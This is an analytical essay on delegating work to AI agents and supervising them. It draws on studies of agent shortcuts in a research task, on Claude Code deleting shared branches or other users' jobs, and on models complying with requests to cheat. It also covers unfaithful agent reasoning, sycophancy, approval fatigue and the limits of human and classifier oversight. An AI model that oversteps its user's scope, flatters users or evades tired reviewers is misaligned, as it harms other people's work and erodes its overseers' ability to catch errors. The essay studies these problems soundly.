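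This resembles Davidson's story of a gunman whose enemy died, as he intended, but was trampled by wild pigs. The researchers got the numbers they wanted by a method they would have forbidden. Whether the result also failed to fit their intent depends on how we describe that intent. If they wanted only a number close to the true one, they got it. But scientists usually want a measurement that others can rely on, and they can't rely on a method that works only when the chosen fly happens to be typical.

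Other errors arise even when the plan is sound. The lead researcher described one that can occur when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python and MATLAB. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. If the agent overlooks this, every label shifts by one video frame and refers to the wrong moment in the fly's movement. The code still runs without an error message, and the graphs look plausible.

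An obvious response is to write fuller instructions, and the laboratory team debated how full to make them. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the form of the output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for handling the data. The supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent to assemble an answer someone else had worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run because the agent had to process more text. Passi and Singh conclude that sparse instructions leave the agent too much discretion, and that exhaustive ones take so much work to write that they defeat the purpose of delegating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found the same drafting burden in contracts.

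The fieldwork doesn't show how often agents take such shortcuts, but it was well suited to catching them because the task was well defined, the researchers knew the right answer, and experts reviewed what the agent had done. Someone using the agent for real research would have received a tidy file and had no particular reason to question it.

### Two misread instructions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from an internal incident log. Claude Code is the company's agent for programming and related work. In the first example, a user asked it to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and a programmer may have some branches on her own computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.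 The user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

In the second, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs there, picked the one with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else.

The first request resembles the office worker's, since its words covered more than the user may have meant. In the second, the user did state the limit that mattered, with the word "my". To apply that limit, the agent judged whose job was whose by the similarity of their names, which was easy to check but not the same as ownership.

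Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from what it calls overeager behaviour. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for one used only for testing. It is overeager when it understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. Deleting shared branches could be either, depending on whether the agent thought they belonged to the user. Better information about who owns what would prevent many honest mistakes, but it wouldn't stop an agent that knows the branches are shared and deletes them anyway because that seems helpful.

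To catch both, Anthropic built a classifier, a second model that can block an action before the agent carries it out. The classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it, so a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it let through about nine (17 per cent).

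In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. So even a model built solely to judge consent can get its extent wrong. People find this hard too, as the law of implied terms suggests, but a human assistant who is unsure can usually go and ask.

The 17 per cent is a rate of missed detections and doesn't measure how often agents overstep. Anthropic collected the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, and it doesn't give the number of sessions they came from. The actions show that working agents sometimes exceed the scope their users gave them, in ways that look like reasonable problem-solving, but the office worker can't use them to estimate how likely this is on any particular night.

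### Who makes the decisions?

The incidents show what can happen when an agent decides something the user should have decided. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined ordinary use, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

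On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around 10 actions per user message, rising to about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. This is roughly what one would expect if people gave agents the kind of partial plan Bratman described and left them to fill in the rest.

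The figures count decisions without weighting them by importance, so we can't conclude from them that people keep the important decisions and delegate the details. "Which files to change" counts as an execution decision in this scheme, but it is the decision that matters most to the office worker. She could make every planning decision in a session and still lose her contracts if the machine chose the wrong files.

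The study also rated each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precise her directions were, what she asked the agent to verify, and whether she corrected the agent more often than it corrected her. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she could state the exact rules a bookkeeping program must follow and notice the unusual case it got wrong.

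The machine tended to work longer on its own when the user had more expertise. A novice's message typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. More expert users also tended to get better results. By the study's strictest measure, 15 per cent of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent at the intermediate level and above. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code produced 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

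These results fit the argument about incomplete specifications. Someone who knows a subject can state more of the limits that matter and is more likely to notice when the agent crosses one she left out. If so, people are best placed to delegate a task when they already understand it well, which makes the evidence on how they acquire that understanding more important.

The comparison is observational, though. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, on the same subject and of similar estimated value, but people who differ in expertise may differ in other ways. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts. If a session is going badly for some other reason, the agent may correct the user more often, which would make her look less expert. The study left out sessions in which agents ran without a user taking part, where people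 have the fewest chances to correct the result. Anthropic was also studying its own product and used its own model to classify the sessions.

The study's measure of success is itself a stand-in for what users wanted. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved her aim and there was evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's own confirmation. Nobody checked what happened afterwards. The fruit fly analysis would probably have qualified, since it passed its test and looked finished. The transcripts can show failures that the user or the software noticed during the session, but not a limit that nobody thought of until the following week.

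### Which intent should count?

The office worker clearly wanted to keep the contracts, and the researchers clearly wanted an average over all the flies. In other cases, what the person wanted can be understood in several ways. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel distinguishes between an AI system that follows a person's instructions, one that follows her intentions, and one that does what she would want if she were rational and informed.

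Suppose a client reopens one of the finished projects on the afternoon the office worker gives her instruction. She hasn't heard about it, but the agent finds the client's message in the folder. If it follows her words, it deletes the contracts and all the drafts. If it follows her purpose, it keeps the contracts and deletes the drafts, including those for the reopened project. If it does what she would want knowing the project had been reopened, it keeps those drafts as well.

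Hardly any researchers think a machine should follow a person's words alone. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Following the person's purpose avoids such results, but the machine must then understand a good deal about language, institutions and what people take for granted. Gabriel also points out that an intention can rest on a mistake, as the office worker's does, or aim at harming someone. A machine working at speed may also reach a choice before the person has formed any intention about it.

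An informed preference corrects the person's mistakes, but nobody can observe it, so the agent has to estimate what she would want. The more confident it is in its estimate, the more readily it will set aside what she asked for. An informed preference can also be immoral, since someone deleting files to hide a fraud may be rational and know all the facts. For reasons like this, Gabriel thinks that no account based only on what a person wants is enough, and that an AI system's principles should also reflect people's interests and moral values.

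The agent could also infer what she wants from her past behaviour, such as which files she has deleted. But many different aims can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about situations that rarely arise. If she has never had to decide about an old contract, her record won't show what she would want done with it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from behaviour are not a sufficient guide, partly because people often choose things that don't benefit them or reflect their values.

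The test of fit, which counts the limits the person would insist on if asked, still seems the most useful standard for deciding whether a result is her own. It covers the contracts, because a single question would have brought them to mind. It doesn't cover the reopened project, because no question about her wishes would have told her that the client had written. If the agent deletes that project's drafts, it has done what she meant, although she will regret it. It would be more helpful to tell her about the message first and, if she is asleep, to leave the drafts alone until morning.

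This suggests that an agent could use what it infers about her purpose to do less than her words allow, as when it spares the contracts, but not to do more, as when it deletes branches she may not have meant. Anthropic's rule about unauthorised actions follows the second half of this principle. An agent that works this way will sometimes leave undone things that the person would gladly have approved, but in a shared folder that matters very little.

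Waiting for permission can do far more harm in other situations. A mover carrying equipment to trauma patients shouldn't put the boxes down and wait for permission to break a vase. Doing less is the cautious choice only when little is lost by waiting, and the machine may have to judge that for itself. Its actions can also affect people other than the one who gave the instruction. If an agent mistakenly cancels a job that belongs to someone else, that person loses her work whether the agent was following its user's words, purpose or informed preferences.

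## Does delegating change what people intend in the first place?

If anyone had asked the office worker about the signed contracts, she would have said to keep them. On other matters she may have had no view yet. If she had cleared the folder herself, she might have noticed an hour in that several rejected drafts contained ideas her team could still use, then stopped deleting and started an archive. Asking her beforehand wouldn't have revealed that wish, because she would have formed it only by reading the drafts.

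If an agent clears the folder overnight, it saves her that hour, but she never comes to want the archive, so delegating has kept an intention from forming. The agent might also sort the remaining files by client, and in the morning she might decide that this is how she wanted them. The machine would then have supplied her intention. A more detailed instruction would not have prevented either outcome, because she had nothing more to specify.

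### Intentions that form during the work

In *Intention Is All You Need*, Sarkar (2024) disputes the idea, popular among technology executives, that people will soon be able to program a computer just by saying what they want. He thinks this idea wrongly assumes that intentions are easy to form and that AI doesn't interfere with them.

Sarkar uses crafts to argue against the first. A carpenter has to work with the grain of the wood, and a watercolour painter with the translucency of the paint. When the material resists, the maker changes the plan. Programmers often work the same way, writing code to find out what the program should do. Sarkar concludes that people can't separate formulating such a problem from solving it. If so, someone who delegates the solving also delegates part of deciding what she wants.

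This is convincing for design, writing and research, but less so for paying an invoice, where the person knows her aim before she starts. It also leaves open whether people have to do the work by hand, or whether looking at results and asking for changes would work as well.

Sarkar disputes the second assumption, arguing that AI supplies intentions by drawing people's work towards similar results, which he calls "mechanised convergence". He cites a study in which 293 people wrote short stories with different amounts of AI help. Those who saw even one AI suggestion wrote stories closer to the average of their group. He also cites a study of 758 management consultants. Most of those with access to ChatGPT kept around 90 per cent of its response, and their ideas varied less than those of consultants without it.

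Similar results are weak evidence that people's intentions have changed. A consultant who keeps most of ChatGPT's answer may have wanted only a quick, adequate answer from the start. Results would also converge if AI helped people avoid the same mistakes. And AI can influence people without making them more alike. Sarkar cites an experiment with 115 people in which those who searched through a chatbot looked for information in a more one-sided way, especially when the chatbot reinforced their views. That would tend to push people who disagree further apart.

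Sarkar's best evidence comes from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with 1,506 participants, some of whom wrote with a language model that favoured one side of an issue. The model affected the opinions they expressed in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The survey measures something about the people, not only their text, though a persuasive article by a human author can shift opinions too. Sarkar describes convergence as an aggregate tendency. He accepts that an individual may experience the AI as merely translating what she meant, and a comparison of groups can't show whether she is right.

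### A faithful machine that narrows choice

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) go further in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, arguing that an AI system could serve people's intentions faithfully and still leave them with less control over their future. Their argument concerns future systems of superhuman intelligence and excludes today's chatbots and self-driving cars.

The argument has three premises. First, intentions have causes, and AI can be one of them. Second, people can't reliably tell when something else is shaping their aims, because the feeling of control depends largely on whether events match what they expected. Third, simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that seeks people's approval will tend to make their wishes simpler.

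The first premise is hard to deny, and research on the sense of agency gives some support to the second. The third is the weakest. To illustrate it, Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person choosing repeatedly among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run. When the value of each option drifted at random, the simulated person chose all four at similar rates over 10,000 steps. They added an AI that recommended whichever option seemed most valuable and slightly raised that option's value. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but the person increasingly chose a single option.

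Small nudges can matter more than their size suggests, because they add up while random steps largely cancel out. Suppose, in a simplified version, that each random step moves an option's value one unit up or down. After 10,000 steps, the value will typically be about √10,000, or 100 units, from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 units in the same direction at each step adds up to 50. After 40,000 steps both figures are 200, and from then on the nudge has the larger effect. The simulation is therefore a fair illustration of how advice with almost no effect on any one day could have a large effect over years.

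But it assumes that recommending an option makes a person value it more and that nothing lowers that value again. Real people get bored, and they have friends who disagree with them. If each step in the simplified version also undid 1 per cent of the distance from the starting value, the nudge would never add more than 0.005 ÷ 0.01, or half a unit. Mitelut and colleagues also programmed the nudge themselves. Their AI did not learn that changing people's values was a good way to win approval, so the simulation can't support their claim that such systems will necessarily do so.

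The simulated person may not have lost anything, either, since she earned considerably more reward with the AI than without it. Mitelut and colleagues count the narrowing as a loss because they define agency by the worthwhile goals a person will be able to pursue. On this definition, a musician who gives up three instruments to master the cello has lost some agency. Yet Bratman thought intentions were for settling questions, which closes off some options. Whether the narrowing is harmful depends on how it came about.

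Mitelut and colleagues argue that designers must make preserving agency a separate goal. They anticipate the objection that a faithful machine would already preserve it, since people don't want a machine to rewrite their aims. But someone who would have objected to the influence beforehand may approve of it afterwards, so checking only her present wishes wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What a vague instruction lets people ask for

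Instructing a machine can affect a person's aims before the machine acts. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent per spot they reported, so reporting every roll as a six paid 60 cents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

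| Who reported | What the person had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Each number | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of examples | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been about equally honest at the start. Köbis and colleagues think the vaguer methods made people more comfortable cheating. A person who cheats by writing rules has to state that a two should be reported as a six, while a person using the dial only has to ask for profit, and the machine works out which rolls to misreport. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were much the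 same.

The result for the dial is less striking than it looks because the researchers counted only one of its seven settings as honest. People turning it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Someone might also have chosen a middle setting because accuracy and profit both sounded desirable. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues changed the labels and when they analysed the reported numbers instead, but neither check removes these problems with the dial. The problems don't affect the fall from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected.

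People usually instruct today's AI agents in sentences, so another of the experiments may be a better guide. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language and classified about a quarter of them as requests to cheat, about the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people. In a later experiment about tax, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 82.9 per cent of income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents.

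The people and models that received the requests differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though they were paid to comply. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die-roll one. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. When a person refuses a request, the refusal makes the one who asked think again about what she wants. A machine that complies removes that resistance, much as an easy tool removes the resistance Sarkar values in wood and paint.

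Delegating to machines can make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game in which a group faces a shared risk. Delegating to other people can also make them more selfish. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people choosing someone to divide money on their behalf tended to pick those who would give least away.

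### When people adopt the machine's words

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. A language model rated whether each conversation could lead the user to false beliefs (reality distortion), to value judgements that were not really their own (value judgement distortion), or to actions at odds with their values (action distortion).

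Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, beyond the potential for it. They found users acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and taking actions they seemed to disown in 0.018 per cent. In the second group, people had typically sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognised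 it and said so in the same conversation. They think their figures are probably too low for this reason. The figures could also include some false cases, since a person whose message has ended a relationship has a motive to disown it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that people's actions or value judgements had departed from their values. People seem to rate a conversation lower when they notice its influence, but those who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

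This bears on the third premise of Mitelut and colleagues. If people approve of answers that mislead them, a developer who trains a system on approval might teach it to mislead. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with a preference model, which scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it much. However, the developers had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a system trained on approval alone might do worse.

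### Aims formed with help

People have always formed their aims with help. A client who visits an architect wanting more light may leave wanting to move the stairs, and most people would see nothing wrong with the architect's influence. Writers find out what they want to say by reading a bad first draft. Sarkar's own account of craft supports this point, because people can also react against a machine's output. If the agent proposes sorting the folder by date, the office worker may realise that she needs it sorted by client.

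She could also ask for three arrangements and compare them. If she were moving the files by hand, she would probably make one and put up with it. Sarkar acknowledges that the effort of writing software used to discourage programmers from exploring and from throwing things away, and that AI greatly reduces that effort. Having fewer details to handle can also help. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator thought more about the flight as a whole when automation did more of the flying.

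The case is strong when a person sees several results and can easily reject them all, but weaker when an agent works overnight and returns one finished folder. Even with a good list of proposals, the office worker would have had to open the rejected drafts to see the ideas in them. Chatbots can also be too agreeable to point out a problem, as an architect does when telling a client that a wall is holding up the roof. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering AI models endorsed what users said more often than other people did, and users trusted those models more.

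Sarkar wants AI to act as a critic that provokes people into thinking. He doubts that giving them more text to read will work, since they usually want less. He hopes designers can build resistance into the tool itself, but doesn't say how.

### Telling a changed intention from a corrupted one

An adviser and a manipulator can both change what someone wants. Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgements and actions reflect her own values. By this standard, changing one's behaviour, deferring to someone else or losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Researchers can't observe a person's values directly, so they need other evidence.

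To find out whether delegating changes what people intend, researchers first need to know what people wanted before the machine made a suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues list "cognitive surrender" among recent terms for the effects of prolonged AI use. The phrase implies that people had a judgement to give up. An experiment can show that they did only if it records their judgement before they see the machine's, or records the judgement of a comparable group that hasn't seen it.

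Suppose an agent advises a random half of a company's staff to file documents by client and the other half to file them by date. In each group, 80 per cent follow the advice, so 80 per cent of the first group file by client, compared with 20 per cent of the second. The advice must therefore have determined the choice for at least 60 per cent of the staff. This shows that the agent influenced their intentions, but not that it corrupted them, because many of the staff may not care how they file things.

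The researchers could then give some people good reasons for the advice and others bad ones. If people given good reasons follow the advice much more readily, they are using the agent as they would an adviser. If bad reasons work just as well, the intention is coming from the agent. The researchers could also reveal that they had chosen the advice at random. Someone with her own reasons for filing by client, perhaps because clients ask for documents by name, would have no reason to change her mind on learning this.

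Finally, they could ask people whether they stand by their choice after some time away from the agent, but before they learn how it turned out. That would separate disowning a choice from regretting its consequences, which can't be done with the messages to Claude. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, researchers could show people each false report and ask whether they would have entered it themselves. Those who say yes probably had the intention already, and the dial only let them avoid stating it. After trying both ways of doing the task, 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This hints that people were uneasy about delegating, although they may have had other reasons.

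These tests become less reliable the longer an influence has lasted. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs in conversation with Claude kept believing them, so a lack of regret doesn't show that a change was sound. Someone whose values have shifted over several years may sincerely endorse the result, and a record of what she used to want would show only that she had changed. Researchers would then have to examine the influence itself, including whether what the machine told her was true and whether she could easily have refused its advice.

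## Can one person supervise agents that act faster than they can read?

The office worker wants more control over the folder, so she sets the agent to ask her before it deletes anything. She reads the first few requests carefully, but several hundred more arrive during the morning while she is trying to write a report. The setting guarantees that the agent will ask her before deleting the signed contract, but not that she will read the 300th request as carefully as the first.

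### What supervising an agent demands

Bainbridge's operators had monitoring as their job, but someone who uses an AI agent usually has other work that the agent is there to help with. Mitchell and colleagues point out that she both uses the agent for her own ends and oversees it. As its overseer, she has to follow the plan and the agent's progress, judge whether each step is correct and safe, and foresee its possible consequences. Before approving a single deletion, the office worker would need to know what the file is, why the agent chose it and whether anyone will want it later, but the request may show her only a file name.

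An agent also produces a great deal to read, including its reasoning, changes of plan, commands and messages to other software, and the work itself. If one instruction led to 2,400 words of output, someone reading 240 words a minute would need ten minutes just to read it, and three such agents would produce three times as much. Even after reading it all, the supervisor may be unable to find out why an agent chose a particular tool, according to Mitchell and colleagues, who cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions.

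Reviewing only the finished work would save time, but some actions leave no trace in it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent running a command that deletes data and exposing secrets by reading a file. Either can happen without changing the code that a programmer later reviews.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. While 83 per cent agreed that agents had reduced their workload, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half reported both, which is plausible because an agent can take over the typing and leave its user with the harder task of reading the code. The activities developers most often found demanding were understanding code they hadn't written and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Line-by-line review couldn't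 keep up with the code agents produced, according to 69 per cent of respondents. The survey recruited people through social media and a paid panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### What the usage records show

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. It also warns that so many requests lead to approval fatigue.

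A careful reviewer could also approve 93 per cent of requests, so the figure does not prove that people grant them unread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them would do harm. One reviewer refuses those 10 and another 60 where she would prefer a different approach, which leaves 93 per cent approved. A second reviewer reaches the same rate by refusing 70 at random, and on average stops fewer than one of the harmful actions.

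Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions and compared users with different amounts of experience. Users can let Claude Code act without any manual approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

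The study also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these judgements from the context of each action. Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes detected a person where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible.

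All these figures are Anthropic's own, and they mostly concern coding. The company acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may keep approving each step for longer or supervise in some other way.

### Has attention eroded or moved?

Anthropic interprets its results as showing that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", much as Frankfurt's driver guides a coasting car without touching the controls.

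Some of the developers' answers to Wu and colleagues support this. Of those asked, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and about half had intervened because it changed more than they had asked. In both cases the agent departed from what the person meant, which a good supervisor should catch. If people were approving most requests without reading them, they also lose little by turning the requests off.

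Mitchell and colleagues interpret the same sort of behaviour as a decline. They argue that people who seldom have to step in lose track of what the agent is doing and then lose the ability to judge it. They also describe how training could make this worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their actions. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and users will then examine the next plan even less. They present this loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

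One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but not to expect people to fail. Turning off approval requests for harmless actions might be a sensible way to adapt.

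Anthropic's best evidence that users remain attentive is that experienced users interrupt more often, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent when the user already had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't count those separately. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on how small the increase was with experience, and even experienced users left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

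The study also reports the two trends separately, so the people who turned off approval may not be the ones who interrupt more. Suppose 40 per cent of experienced users' turns run without approval, and people interrupt 5 per cent of those, the same rate as new users. If they interrupted about 12 per cent of the other turns, the overall rate would still be 9 per cent. People would then be watching least closely where they had stopped approving actions.

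The most experienced users also use the product unusually often. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have supervised differently from the start, in which case the figures partly reflect who keeps using the product.

Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about several habits and found no sign that those who gave agents more freedom had shifted their attention, either by looking harder at the actions they did approve or by relying more on safeguards such as restricted access. In 48 of 77 comparisons between the freedom developers allowed in an activity and their approval of a type of action, those who allowed more freedom approved actions without close review more often. None of the 110 comparisons between freedom and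 safeguards showed a significant link.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that was not significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent), and this held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

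The survey relies on self-reports, and approving something without close review isn't always careless, since a developer may be working on a disposable copy where nothing can go badly wrong. Still, there is fairly good evidence that people pay less attention to permission requests, and much less evidence that they now direct that attention to anything more useful.

### How many mistakes get through?

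Neither the 93 per cent figure nor the February study shows how many harmful actions people missed. The log looks the same whether a user allows a harmful action or a harmless one. To count the misses, someone would have to review the allowed actions and decide which of them did harm.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The researchers planted an error in the agent's code for four of the tasks, and the code for the other two was correct. Two of the errors caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment pointing to the problem, while the checks didn't detect the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent.

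The reviewers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of the misses.

People who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than those who rarely did, so practice with agents may not be enough to make someone a good supervisor. Skill in the programming language seemed to matter more. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

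A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task that had failed its check, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that a single success can make people less alert.

The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with usage records. When participants fixed a hidden error, they had spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements. A log that counts messages and interruptions would not record this kind of supervision, so a user who rarely interrupts could be inattentive or reading closely.

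The 39 per cent can't be used as an estimate for ordinary work. Four of the six tasks contained an error, probably a far higher proportion than people usually meet, and the vigilance research suggests that participants would catch a smaller share if errors were rarer. On the other hand, they would never have to rely on the code they approved, so they had less reason to check it than a programmer at work. They were also reviewing finished code, and someone deciding whether to permit a deletion may have less information.

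*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that organisations insert known errors into the stream of requests and record how many their reviewers catch. For errors taken from past work, it suggests comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have enough time. The difference would show how many errors they miss because of the load. The report warns that scrutiny can weaken long before a failure gets through, so an organisation with no recorded accidents may still have reviewers who have stopped reading the requests.

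### When more requests mean less safety

If nobody can read everything, someone has to choose what a person will read. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that referring more actions to a reviewer does not always make a system safer. The paper compares a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and she has used up attention that she needed for the dangerous one.

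A reviewer can stop a dangerous action only if the system refers it to her and she recognises the danger. The chance of both is the chance that the system refers the action multiplied by the chance that she then recognises the danger. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Requests a day | Chance that the system refers the dangerous action | Chance that the reviewer then catches it | Chance that she stops it |
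|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Increasing the number of requests from 5 to 50 is worthwhile, because the chance that a dangerous action is referred to the reviewer rises by half, while her chance of catching it falls by less than a quarter. Increasing the number from 50 to 500 raises the chance of referral by only a ninth and reduces her chance of catching the action by more than two-thirds. With 500 requests, she would have to catch more than 63 per cent of dangerous actions to do better than she did with 50.

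Turan explored this trade-off in a simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A combination of fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and the simulation referred every action above a chosen score to an imaginary reviewer. Her reliability after ℓ requests is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is her capacity. She catches everything until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 gets there at request 65.

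When the simulation referred every action to this reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. The lowest figure was 42 per cent, when it referred 64 per cent of the actions. Doubling her capacity to 50 cut the share that got through to 39 per cent when every action was referred, and to 22 per cent at best, when 72 per cent were. Even the best results were this high because the scoring was poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones in this difficult set.

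Turan states that this is a model, not a study of people. The finding that referring everything is worse follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody has yet measured how quickly reviewers of agents tire. The model's reviewer never takes a break and never becomes more alert when she sees something suspicious. If real reviewers recover during breaks, extra requests will do less damage than in the model. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, so more danger could get through at every level.

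In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who let agents do more without asking also more often approved actions without close review. This is another result that fits poorly with the model of attention as a budget, under which those developers should have more attention for each remaining request. It doesn't refute the model, because a trusting person may both allow more freedom and read less. But it suggests that reducing the number of requests will not by itself make people read the rest.

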